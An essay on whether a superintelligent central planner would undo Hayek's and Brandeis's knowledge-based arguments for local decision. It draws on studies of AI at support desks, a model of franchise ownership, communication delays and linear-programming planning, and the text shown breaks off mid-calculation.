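# Whether superintelligent knowledge would end Hayek's case for local decision

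## What Hayek and Brandeis argued

Local decision means that the people or governments of a place have the final say on a matter there. Two of its best-known defences come from Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist, and Louis Brandeis (1856–1941), a justice of the United States Supreme Court. In 1945 Hayek argued that the people on the spot should decide how resources are used, because no central authority can know what they know. Brandeis had argued in 1932 that American states should be free to try new economic policies, because nobody knows in advance which ones will work.

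Hayek and Brandeis both gave epistemic reasons for local decision, meaning reasons that rest on what people know, who knows it, or how they come to know it. Such reasons can lose force when somebody comes to know more, and a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, might know a great deal more. Suppose a government, here called the centre, relied on one to make choices that bind every place. Whether the centre would still lack what Hayek and Brandeis thought it lacked depends on exactly what that was.

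### Hayek on scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, began by supposing that one mind had all the relevant information, knew everybody's preferences and knew all the available means. Finding the best use of resources would then be a matter of pure logic. Economists had already worked out that, in the best allocation, the rate at which one good or resource can replace another must be the same in every use. If one factory could replace a ton of tin with a ton of copper, while another would need three, then moving a ton of tin from the first factory to the second would save two tons of copper. Once no such swap remains, the allocation can't be improved.

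Hayek objected that society never faces the problem in this form, because no single mind ever has all the facts. They exist as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the heads of separate people. Everyone plans, so the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should plan separately and compete. Hayek thought the answer depended on whether it is easier to bring all the scattered knowledge to the authority or to give individuals the extra information they need to fit their plans to those of others. In 1945 he was sure the second was easier, but the answer can change when the means of communication change.

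He then divided knowledge into two kinds. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and he granted that a body of well-chosen experts might hold the best of it, though someone would still have to choose the experts. The other kind is knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. His followers call it local knowledge, a phrase Hayek never used, according to Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate*. His examples include a machine that stands idle for part of the day, a surplus stock that a firm could draw on during an interruption, and a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers. He argued that nearly everyone has some useful knowledge of this kind that others lack, and that others benefit from it only if the person who has it makes the decision or cooperates in it.

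Hayek gave two reasons why a letter from the shipper to the planning office would not be enough, even though most of these facts would fit in one. The first is speed. Economic problems arise only because things change, he wrote, and goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails. Economists overlook this because they look at totals, which are far steadier than the details beneath them. The second is that an office producing statistics has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a given decision. A planner who works from statistics must therefore find some way to leave such decisions to what Hayek called the "man on the spot".

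That person sees only his own surroundings, but almost anything that happens in the world could affect what he should do. Hayek's solution is the price system, which he illustrated with tin. If a new use for tin appears or a mine closes, the price rises either way, and tin users learn all they need to know, which is to use less. Some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive, as do the substitutes for those. The adjustment spreads through the whole economy, though hardly anyone involved knows what caused it. Hayek compared a producer watching prices to an engineer watching a few dials.

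Hayek did not think that the price system was perfect, and he noted that it works worse as prices become rigid. But he thought that even a single planner with complete data for a small economy would need something like prices. Without an index of value for each scarce resource, the planner would have to solve the whole problem again at every small change. Hayek also allowed that one mind with all the information might have reached the same result as the tin market. He called this "just conceptually possible", but objected that no such mind exists.

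The essay came late in a debate about socialism. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises, Hayek's mentor in Vienna, had argued that a state which owned all factories and land would have no market prices for them, and so could not tell an efficient method of production from a wasteful one. Some socialist economists accepted the point and tried to answer it. Oskar Lange proposed that a central planning board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error. Abba Lerner also wanted to keep prices, because they lead people who pursue their own interest to serve the general interest. Hayek welcomed this agreement that prices are useful. But he still objected to economists who treat all the facts as given to one mind, as he thought Joseph Schumpeter had recently done, and so assume away what they should explain. He also went further than Mises, who had complained of socialism's poor incentives as well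 as its missing information, as Econlib recounts. Hayek held that planners would lack the information even if incentives were not a problem.

### Brandeis on untried policy

Brandeis made his argument in a case about ice. In 1925 Oklahoma declared making and selling ice a public business, much like supplying water or gas. Nobody could enter it without a licence from the state's Corporation Commission, which could refuse a newcomer if existing plants already met local needs. The New State Ice Company had a licence and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City. When Liebmann bought land there and began building a rival plant without applying for a licence, the company sued to stop him.

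He won in two lower courts and then, with two justices dissenting, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Justice George Sutherland wrote for the majority that selling ice was an ordinary trade like the grocer's or the shoemaker's, and that the licence rule kept out competitors and fostered monopoly. He added that calling the rule an experiment did not save it, because the Constitution puts certain essentials of liberty beyond the reach of experiments. The Court has never overruled the decision, but according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, later rulings recognizing broad legislative authority have in effect superseded it.

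Brandeis would have upheld the law, and most of his dissent describes the ice trade. Oklahoma is hot, and in 1932 a household refrigerator was something of a luxury there. Ice melts, so each plant serves a small area, and a second plant in a small town mostly duplicates costs. Before 1925 only six or seven localities, with at most 235,000 of the state's roughly two million people, had had even a semblance of competition. The commission had been regulating the trade for 17 years. Brandeis admitted that the law fostered monopoly by design, but the commission could end a monopoly when the public interest required it. He left it chiefly to the legislature to judge whether local conditions called for such a rule, because the legislature was familiar with those conditions and the Court could not know all the relevant facts.

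That last step sounds like Hayek, but it protects a law that his argument would oppose. Brandeis was defending a state's power to plan an industry and to turn away Liebmann, who wanted to build a factory with his own money. Hayek described the delegation of planning to organized industries, in other words monopoly, as a halfway house that few people like when they see it. Fifteen years later, in *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek (1960) made the point more generally. He wrote that the argument for liberty allows any amount of voluntary organization, and is directed against exclusive privileges and against the use of coercion to stop others from trying to do better. Yet Hayek also agreed with Brandeis on some points, and opened a chapter of the same book with Brandeis's warning, from a different dissent, against well-meaning governments that encroach on freedom.

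Near the end of the ice dissent, in the passage that made it famous, Brandeis turned to the Great Depression. Some businessmen wanted to extend Oklahoma's rule to the whole economy, so that nobody could put new capital into an industry with too much capacity unless he first proved a need. "Whether that view is sound nobody knows", Brandeis wrote, and he listed the difficulties. Gathering the knowledge for so many judgments would alone be a formidable task, and each judgment would also require a measure of prophecy. The demands on human intelligence and on the character of those in charge would be worse still: "Man is weak and his judgment is at best fallible."

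A reader might expect him to conclude that governments should leave industry alone. He concluded that they should experiment. People used to say that something was as impossible as flying, and then inventors flew, after much trial and error. A federation offers a cheap way of doing the same with policy, because "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory", and the rest of the country runs no risk. Ignorance justifies the trial, and the small scale of the trial limits the damage if it goes wrong. (Whether states do learn from one another in this way is a matter of evidence, which the dissent does not supply.)

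Brandeis's dissent supports local decision less than its reputation suggests. It claimed the power to experiment for both "the States and the Nation." Tarr, in *Laboratories of Democracy?*, argues that the laboratory image has little to do with federalism. He traces it to Scientific Management, an early twentieth-century movement that studied jobs systematically to find the most efficient way of doing each one. He thinks the hope for scientific policy behind the image works against lasting differences between states, presumably because once one state's experiment has settled a question, the others have no reason to keep doing something else. If Tarr is right, Brandeis's reason for letting states differ holds only while the best policy is unknown.

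### The premise they share

Both arguments start from ignorance, though at first of different things. The tin user in Hayek's essay lacks facts that other people already have. In Brandeis's ice case, nobody has the missing fact because nobody has tried the policy for long enough to find out. Pooling everything people knew in 1932 would have helped with the first kind of ignorance but done little for the second.

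By 1960 Hayek had widened his argument to cover both. He rested the case for individual freedom chiefly on "the inevitable ignorance of all of us", even the wisest, about much of what our welfare depends on. He reasoned that since we rarely know who knows best, we should let many people try things and see what emerges. He accepted that if there were omniscient men, "there would be little case for liberty". Some defenders of freedom think he conceded too much, because on their view a right to run one's own life does not depend on who knows more.

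Hayek's concession is narrower than it looks when quoted alone, because omniscience, as he described it, would include knowledge of our future wants and desires as well as of everything that affects our present ones. A superintelligence could be far cleverer than any person and still not know all of that. Hayek added in his next sentence that individual liberty would make complete foresight impossible. Free people do things nobody planned, others react, and this leads to new tools and wants, so a forecaster has more and more to predict. Allowing only actions whose results are already known could make people more predictable, but Hayek imagined a civilization that did this and came to a standstill, because nothing happened any more that anyone could learn from.

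### From the manager to the state

Hayek's person on the spot owns or manages something. He notices the idle machine, watches prices, and loses money if he misjudges. Brandeis's local decision-maker is a state government, which binds people who disagree with it and pays for its mistakes with their money. Oklahoma in 1932 was local compared with Washington, but to Liebmann, with his half-built plant, its Corporation Commission was the central planner. An argument for leaving decisions to owners can therefore count against leaving them to states. Hayek's test was whether people may try alternatives or whether one agency has the exclusive right to stop them. Other states could do without a law like Oklahoma's ice law, but nobody in Oklahoma could build a plant that the commission thought unnecessary.

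In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) identifies five conditions in Hayek's 1945 argument. Knowledge is dispersed among many people. Much of it is local and often tacit, which means that people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. Circumstances change too quickly for a central authority to keep up. Prices condense what each person needs to know about the rest. Competition and property rights keep the prices working. The first three conditions are problems for a legislature as much as for a merchant. The argument is weakest for governments on prices, since a governor cannot learn from a price what a neighbouring state's school reform cost and achieved. Gogoll describes a similar gap inside software companies, where a developer may know a detail with ethical consequences, such as how long a system keeps data that a user has deleted, but nothing comparable to a price carries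 it to the people who decide.

Governments may have substitutes for prices. Hayek called action by local authorities the next best solution where private initiative cannot provide a service, on the condition that people can move. Most people never will, but he expected enough of them to move, especially the young and enterprising, to keep local authorities competing on service and cost. Vanberg and Kerber, in *Institutional Competition Among Jurisdictions*, treat competition among governments, like competition among firms, as a process that creates knowledge. Dorf and Sabel instead rely on a duty to report. In the form of government they call democratic experimentalism, local bodies are broadly free to set goals and use what they know about their own situation, while regional and national bodies require them to share what they learn with others facing similar problems. This is perhaps the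 closest anyone has come to combining Hayek's argument with Brandeis's, and it gives the centre a permanent role. Neither substitute fully gives governments what prices give the merchant, because people moving house is a much less precise signal than a change in the price of tin, and local bodies can make their own reports flattering.

Epstein takes up that last point in *The Uses and Limits of Local Knowledge*, and his complaint applies well to the ice commission. People who appear before a tribunal are tempted to tell its members what they want to hear, and the tribunal can seldom detect this, so rights often go to whoever makes the slickest presentation. By contrast, a buyer who misstates what tin is worth to him mostly hurts himself. Epstein nevertheless thinks Hayek was wrong to celebrate intuition, since computers had overtaken the best chess players and the traders who relied on instinct,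 and baseball managers had begun to choose players by calculation. He thinks firms should be free to decide whether a hunch or a program serves them better. On his account, the case for decentralization never depended on local knowledge being superior. This matters here because a farmer could take all of a superintelligence's advice and still be the one who decides what to plant.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in Project Syndicate in 2023, also reads Hayek as calling for decentralization in a broad sense, which took the form of markets. He concludes, as many of Hayek's admirers would not have expected, that keeping knowledge and decisions dispersed may require more regulation if a large share of humanity comes to get its information from the same AI model, run by one of a few companies.

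### Four powers a superintelligence might have

The question of whether a superintelligence would know enough to decide for everyone combines four questions. Could it collect local facts, including those that never reach a statistical office? Could it compute the best use of resources from those facts? Could it forecast what people will choose, including in circumstances that have not yet arisen? And would people in every place have good reason to trust it to use what it knows for their purposes? These questions closely match Brandeis's list of obstacles to planning: knowledge, intelligence, prophecy and character.

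It is possible to have some of the four powers without the others. A chess program computes very well but doesn't need to collect information, because both players can see the whole board. A tax office may hold the accounts of every firm in a country without being able to tell which of them should expand. A system with complete data on every warehouse and order book today could still wrongly predict what people will want after an invention that nobody has made yet.

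Hayek and Brandeis did not rely equally on the problems of collecting knowledge, computation, forecasting and trust. Hayek's 1945 essay is mainly about collecting knowledge, and doing so quickly enough. He treated the computation as solvable in principle and set aside the planners' motives. His passage on omniscience is about forecasting. Trust hardly enters either argument, while Brandeis thought intelligence and character were the more serious obstacles. Acemoglu's example in Project Syndicate shows why trust should be treated separately. He writes that Stalin had sufficient information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s did not come from a failure to compute the right allocation.

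## Collecting what the people on the spot know

Most of the facts in Hayek's 1945 examples, such as the idle machine, could be written down and sent to someone else, and firms now collect many facts of this kind without anyone having to report them. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) suggest that a shopkeeper might once have known about a truck's half-filled journeys or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream when a distant executive did not. They argue that Walmart's head office can now know more than the shopkeeper by running machine learning on detailed sales records.

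Useful knowledge is harder to collect when the person who has it doesn't want to share it, or when it is tacit and she can't write it down.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes his best-known statement of it, that "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists could not describe the small steering corrections that keep a bicycle upright, and reading a description does not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi wrote that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill.

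Polanyi was right that drivers can't tell us what they know, but cars now drive themselves well without anyone having written it down. An ordinary computer program needs explicit instructions, but a machine-learning system works them out from a record of what skilled people did and, usually, of how things turned out.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how AI turns local knowledge into something a firm can store. Software reads old paper records. Other systems learn from vehicle fleets' sensor data, transcripts of conversations, or recordings of where experts look. AI also finds patterns that no person knew, for example in protein structures or fraudulent payments, so a centre could learn things about a town that its residents never knew. The results are stored in databases and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), which cost almost nothing to copy.

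### The support desk

The best-documented case comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong. The best agents tended to ask more questions before offering a solution.

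An AI supplier trained a system on the company's past chats, starting from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The supplier labelled the chats with outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it had taken, and gave extra weight to the chats of top performers. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain, much of what those agents do is hard to quantify, including judging when to ask a clarifying question and calming a tense customer. The system learned these patterns from the text and suggested replies during live chats, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

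The company introduced the system mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Because the company could train only a few people at a time, members of the same team got access months apart, and the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Access raised problems solved per hour by 0.30, or about 15 percent, from an average of 1.97. The weakest fifth of agents gained 36 percent. The strongest fifth had no significant gain, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with the system and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. Managers chose who got access first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small randomized pilot gave similar results.

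There is some evidence that the assistant passed on the know-how of the best agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how similar agents' messages were in meaning, on a scale that ends at 1. Among agents with the assistant, the similarity between strong and weak agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61. That is a large step, since a strong agent's own messages from before and after scored only 0.67 against each other. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because customers may have started asking about different things. A better clue is that agents who had used the assistant for some months still finished chats faster during software outages than they had before they got it. The effect was clearest among those who had followed its advice closely, though these estimates are noisy because outages were rare.

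I think the study is good evidence that a firm can copy tacit skill without anyone describing it, even with a model far weaker than those of 2026.

It is weaker evidence about Hayek's local knowledge. The system copied a general skill in supporting a fairly stable product, which was useful to thousands of agents at once. Customers still had to type in their particular circumstances. The system made no suggestion where it had too little training data, and it saved the most time on moderately rare problems, which appeared often enough in the training data but which an individual agent had seldom seen. The agents also made the final decisions, and on average they followed only 38 percent of the suggestions.

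A later experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, had a cleaner design. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, gave a randomly chosen group of support agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The agents worked faster and got higher customer ratings, but the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly. Weaker agents again gained most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. These agents trusted the assistant less and used it less, so blind reliance is an unlikely cause. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted their routine, since they handle several chats at once and began to leave each one for longer.

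Other research has found similar gains for weaker workers, though not everywhere. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials at a university, reviews this work and reports that the gaps between weaker and stronger users narrow when the AI has expertise the weaker users lack, or does a task it is reliably good at. Results were worse when users had to judge the advice themselves. For example, entrepreneurs in Kenya got open-ended business advice and had to decide which parts to act on, which presumably depended on facts about their own shops and customers that the AI did not have.

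### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a model to work out who should be in control if at least some local knowledge can be transferred. It has two local managers and a headquarters, for example the managers of two cafés and the company whose brand they use. The parties first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can spell out, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they divide the proceeds, and each party's share depends partly on what it could earn without the others. A manager who owns her café can keep trading if talks with headquarters break down, so she has more reason to make the effort.

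The model divides the proceeds using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average of what it adds by joining, taken over every order in which the parties could join. Headquarters and the two managers can join in six orders. In three of them a manager joins before headquarters, and because the model rules out deals between the two managers alone, she adds only what she can produce by herself. In one order she joins when only headquarters is there, and in the other two she joins last. Her reward for extra effort therefore gives a weight of 1/2 to what the effort is worth when she works alone, 1/6 to what it is worth when she works with headquarters only, and 1/3 to what it is worth when all three work together.

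The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor, at least 1, by which effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together instead of only one café's. Local autonomy, α, is the share, between 0 and 1, of the value of her effort that a manager could get by working alone instead of with headquarters.

Call the value of a little extra effort *v* when the manager and headquarters have only her café to work with. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager gets nothing from working alone, but her effort with headquarters is worth λ*v*, to which the rule gives a weight of 1/6. If she owns her café, she gets *v*/6 from working with headquarters and α*v*/2 from being able to work alone. The part that depends on all three working together is the same either way. So she tries harder under central ownership if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 +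 α/2, which simplifies to

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has stronger reasons to invest when it owns everything, so above this threshold everyone tries harder under central ownership and the total is larger. If a manager alone could get a fifth of the value (α = 0.2), λ must exceed 1.6.

None of this works if the managers' knowledge can't be transferred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent Hayek's case by assuming that a café is useless to anyone who lacks its manager's knowledge, and that only the manager can hold it. A headquarters that owns both cafés but has the cooperation of only one manager can then run only her café, so λ doesn't affect the comparison. Headquarters has the same incentives whoever owns the cafés, while a manager who owns hers can also earn something alone, so local ownership is better however large λ is. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, the condition λ >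 1 + 3α applies again.

Headquarters also has to cope with everything it takes over. In the larger version of the model there are N managers, and headquarters can process the affairs of only K of them, so only those K benefit from coordination. If the managers are alike, central ownership wins when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With two managers and enough capacity for both, this is the earlier condition. The table shows the threshold for ten cafés.

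| Cafés that headquarters can process | Threshold for λ if α = 0.2 | Threshold for λ if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 5 of 10 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

At α = 0.2, a headquarters that can handle only two cafés needs coordination to multiply the value of effort more than sixfold. One that can handle all ten needs an improvement of about a quarter. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, because models can read up to a couple of thousand pages at once and look up facts in much larger stores. (Finding the best plan from all that information is a further problem.)

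These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership may still be better when λ is below the threshold, because the extra effort of headquarters can outweigh the effort the managers no longer make. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no estimates of λ or α for a real industry, so the formula shows the direction of AI's effect but not whether it is large enough to favor central ownership. The parties in the model also choose the arrangement together, a choice that people living under a central government have not usually had.

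### Cookies, groceries and a reply

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's business examples predate today's AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 a system was generating restocking orders for each store. Head office managers, not store managers, decided which items each store would carry. Across American retail, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent.

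The Mrs. Fields and Walmart cases show that a chain can take many decisions away from its shops, at least where the shops sell much the same things. Sales and traffic data were enough for the decisions each company wanted to make, so neither had to capture everything a good shopkeeper knows. The figures on concentration are weaker evidence, since large retailers have grown for many reasons, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not continue with more powerful AI. They also mention that Anthropic let an AI model make the key decisions for a small online shop, which failed to make a profit.

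Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks this argument covers only one direction in which knowledge can travel. His *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge sits at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the manual already spells out many of the local decisions. If AI can copy what headquarters knows, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage her stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, as the internet did, and thinks the argument gives no reason to expect otherwise. Online platforms such as Shopify already let small sellers share tools while each runs its own business.

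In the model's terms, Goldfarb's restaurant owner has a higher α, and the table shows how that changes the threshold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that local decisions can become the better choice when headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to transfer, but they still expect centralized decisions to be better where the gains from coordination are large. The support-desk study fits Goldfarb's account rather well, because novices received the best agents' skill and then made their own decisions. Goldfarb has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms. He also doesn't assume that dispersing these abilities would be good, since it would help people who want to mount cyberattacks too.

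Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give their own reasons why some decisions might stay local. People read faces and handle objects well, cope with rare situations that training data barely covers, and have tastes that are hard to predict. Laws may require a human to decide. Even an economy run entirely by machines might leave some control with separate AI agents, because no contract can foresee everything. But they expect the human advantages to shrink as AI improves, which nearly follows from their definition of transformative AI as a system able to do all human cognitive work.

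Rare situations are probably the least of these difficulties for a superintelligence, since it could reason about a case it had never seen. But it would still need to find out that the case had arisen. It could infer some facts, as when a factory's electricity use shows that a machine is idle. Other facts leave no trace outside somebody's head, and greater intelligence would not help it discover those.

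### The bank manager

The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and funds prototypes for people who build AI, raises a harder objection. It asks readers to imagine a bank manager meeting a local business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. The manager senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and changes since their earlier meetings, but she doesn't add these up one by one and could not list them afterwards.

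A planner could answer by filming such meetings and training a model on the results, as the makers of self-driving cars did with driving. The Institute replies that somebody must first decide what to record. The file might include the transcript, the accounts and whether the loan went bad, but leave out the handshake and the pauses between words. Whoever chose those items had already judged what matters in such a meeting, and the model was supposed to learn that judgement. On this view, every dataset contains tacit decisions by its makers that a system trained on it can't detect.

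The point about missing cues seems the easier one to answer. A bank can record sound and video as well as text, and nobody needs to know beforehand which pause gives a borrower away, because a model can learn that in training. The bank manager also notices only some things, and she learned what to notice from a limited number of borrowers. If the handshake turns out to matter, the bank can add a sensor. That would be expensive and many customers would hate it, but neither objection shows that the information can't be collected.

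The choice of what counts as success is harder to avoid. The AI supplier at the support desk did not tell its system which phrases to use, but it decided that fast, successful chats were the ones to imitate. Alibaba's assistant improved the service if judged by customer ratings, but not if judged by how many people came back with the same problem. A bank that trains on repaid loans has a similar difficulty, since it never learns what would have happened to the people it turned away. It may also care about things that repayment doesn't measure, such as keeping a town's only bakery open, and more data about the loan meeting won't settle how much those things should count.

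The Cosmos Institute considers several replies for the planner. A system that talks to clients itself and learns from what happens might develop its own way of probing them, and might absorb tacit knowledge without anyone specifying what to look for. It might also have something like a stake in the outcome. The Institute answers that the bank manager's attention is sharp because she has to live with her reputation, her customers and her employer at once, and can't reduce them to one score. That may well explain how she became good at her job, but it doesn't show that nothing else could become as good another way. The Institute admits that future systems might meet its objections, but puts the burden of proof on those who expect them to.

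### Knowledge that people keep to themselves

Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by Mira Murati, made a related argument in July 2026. In *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, it wrote that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" by people who acquired it through their work, not because planners lack intelligence. A chef working on a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging a display are always learning from the results, so a database of what they know would soon be out of date. The company accepts that AI can advance quickly on its own in chess and mathematics, where the goal can be stated exactly and no information is hidden. It thinks that most work is different, and that AI should therefore be as widely distributed as the knowledge is.

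Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that its first model, Inkling, was not the strongest available and that the company was selling it on how easily customers could adapt it. The weights are free, but the company charges for adapting them on its own platform, according to the investor Tunguz in *What does a bare-bones pickup truck have in common*. Thinking Machines openly says that it gains when customers use what sets them apart, whereas a lab with one model for everybody gains by absorbing those differences. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and labs with one model for everybody have the opposite interest.

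Its four adjectives do not matter equally, however. At the support desk, a system captured some tacit skill, and tills and sensors collect many local facts. A one-off survey can't keep up with fleeting knowledge, but a system that receives data all day might, provided that people go on doing the work that generates it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw a risk here. The best support agents increasingly followed the system's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work, and if they contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the system will have less to learn from.

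Thinking Machines' own product also counts against its argument. It helps organizations train a model's weights on their special expertise, and if that works, the expertise is stored in a file that somebody could copy and give to a competitor or a ministry. The owner's right to refuse and any security protecting the file would stop them, but nothing in the nature of the knowledge would. Thinking Machines wants organizations to own the models they adapt. Its case is therefore about who should own the captured knowledge, much as in the model of the cafés.

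The hardest part of Hayek's argument for a superintelligence to overcome is that people hold some knowledge privately. A shopkeeper who makes a living from knowing her customers has good reason not to hand that knowledge to somebody who could then run the shop without her. She might refuse or send misleading information, and she knows things about her own wishes and plans that no sensor in the shop will pick up. A government could compel her to install sensors more easily than it could compel her to be candid. Better technology for collecting data doesn't settle whether a central authority could give her reason to report honestly, because that depends on incentives and promises.

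### How fast a message can travel

Hayek's other worry was speed, which physics limits for any intelligence because no signal travels faster than light. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention trading programs that run close to the exchange's computers, and combat drones that must react within milliseconds. They also mention Mars, for which they give a round-trip delay of about 4.3 to 21 minutes.

That range is for a one-way message. According to NASA's *Space Communications*, a signal from Mars takes about 4 minutes to reach the Earth when the planet is nearest and about 24 when it is farthest, so a message and its reply take roughly 8 to 48 minutes. A classroom exercise, SERC's *Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations*, gives a two-way delay of between eight and a half and 45 minutes. The correction strengthens the paper's point, because a controller on Earth would wait about twice as long as the paper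 suggests.

On Earth the limit matters much less. Light covers half the distance around the planet, about 20,000 kilometres, in 0.07 seconds. Real networks are slower, but a question and its answer can still cross the world in well under a second. That delay is too long for stock trading, some kinds of fighting, and stopping a car before it hits a child, but it is short enough for redirecting a shipment of tin and makes no difference to a school board that takes a year to change its timetable.

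The delay doesn't require that the people on the spot decide, either. In December 2025 NASA had generative AI on Earth plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars, using images taken from orbit. NASA explains that the lag makes it impossible to steer the rover by remote control, so the rover has to choose its path as it goes. NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a tool that lets planners see afterwards why it took one path over another. But the rover was following a route planned on Earth. A centre that needed quick reactions in every town could likewise put a copy of its own system in each one to pursue the centre's aims. The decisions would be fast and well informed about the town, but its people would still not have the final say.

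## Computing a plan and fitting it to each place

Hayek thought that if the centre had every fact it needed about machines, stocks and wants, the rest would be a matter of pure logic. One method for this is linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out in 1939 to solve practical problems in industry. It finds the mix of goods with the greatest total value that the available resources can produce. It assumes that making twice as much of something always takes twice the inputs.

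### A plan that produces its own prices

Imagine an economy with 100 tons of tin and two uses for it. A batch of cans takes 1 ton and is worth 4 to the people who will use it. A batch of bearings takes 2 tons and is worth 10, but nobody has a use for more than 30 batches. If *c* is the number of batches of cans and *b* the number of batches of bearings, the planner has to make

4*c* + 10*b*

as large as possible while keeping *c* + 2*b* ≤ 100 and *b* ≤ 30. Bearings are worth 5 per ton of tin and cans only 4, so the best plan makes all 30 batches of bearings, which takes 60 tons, and turns the other 40 tons into cans. The total value is 460.

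One more ton of tin would go into cans and add 4 to the total. Economists call this 4 the shadow price of tin. The planner gets it from the calculation, without anyone buying or selling tin. Someone considering a batch of tin toys that takes 3 tons and is worth 11 can see that the tin would cost 12 and drop the idea without looking at the rest of the plan. If a mine closes and only 50 tons are left, all of it goes into bearings and another ton would add 5, so the price rises from 4 to 5. The can factory then stops, much as Hayek's tin users cut back without knowing why.

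The example answers part of Mises's objection, because a planner who knows the techniques and what the final goods are worth can calculate prices for materials and machines without a market. It is less of a problem for Hayek, who expected even a fully informed planner to need something like prices. Besides setting the price, the planner has to tell the can factory to make 40 batches, because at 4 per ton the factory breaks even however much it makes.

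The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) stressed in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that the planner also has to get the values of 4 and 10 from somewhere. Kantorovich fixed the proportions of the goods, for example three diapers to every towel, and made as much as possible in those proportions, but somebody still has to choose the proportions. A firm can maximize profit, but a planner for the whole economy sets the prices from which profit is calculated. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but the officials who filled in the details would be making value judgements of their own. Shalizi thinks planners would need to watch what sells and what doesn't, as shops do. A superintelligence could presumably learn a great deal from sales, if people's wants are settled enough to count as data.

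### Lange's second

In Lange's trial-and-error scheme of the 1930s, the board would raise the price of a good in short supply and lower the price of one in surplus until supply and demand matched, without needing to solve any equations. Later economists changed what the firms and the board send each other, and Shalizi's *Planned Economies* (2021) lists several versions. In Geoffrey Heal's 1969 version, firms report how much an extra unit of each resource would add to their output. In Martin Weitzman's 1970 version, the board sends each firm a production target, and a firm that can't meet it replies with one it could meet. After enough rounds, the board has a good enough picture of what the economy can do. None of these boards has to collect every fact about every factory beforehand, but all of them depend on honest answers.

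Computers seemed to make the rounds of trial and error unnecessary. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities, and according to the Cosmos Institute the CIA was alarmed enough to set up a task force. Lange's "The Computer and the Market" came out in 1967, two years after his death. He wrote that if he were rewriting his reply to Hayek, he would ask "so what's the trouble?", because an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the age of electronics.

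Shalizi estimated how long the calculation would take. The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and by 2012 a commercial program could solve a linear programme with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop machine. He generously assumed one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each good in each place. With a thousand places, which he thought a very low figure, there are 12 billion variables.

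For *n* variables, *m* constraints and an answer within ε of the best possible, the best guarantee he knew of was a number of steps proportional to

(*m* + *n*)<sup>3/2</sup> × *n*² × log(1/ε).

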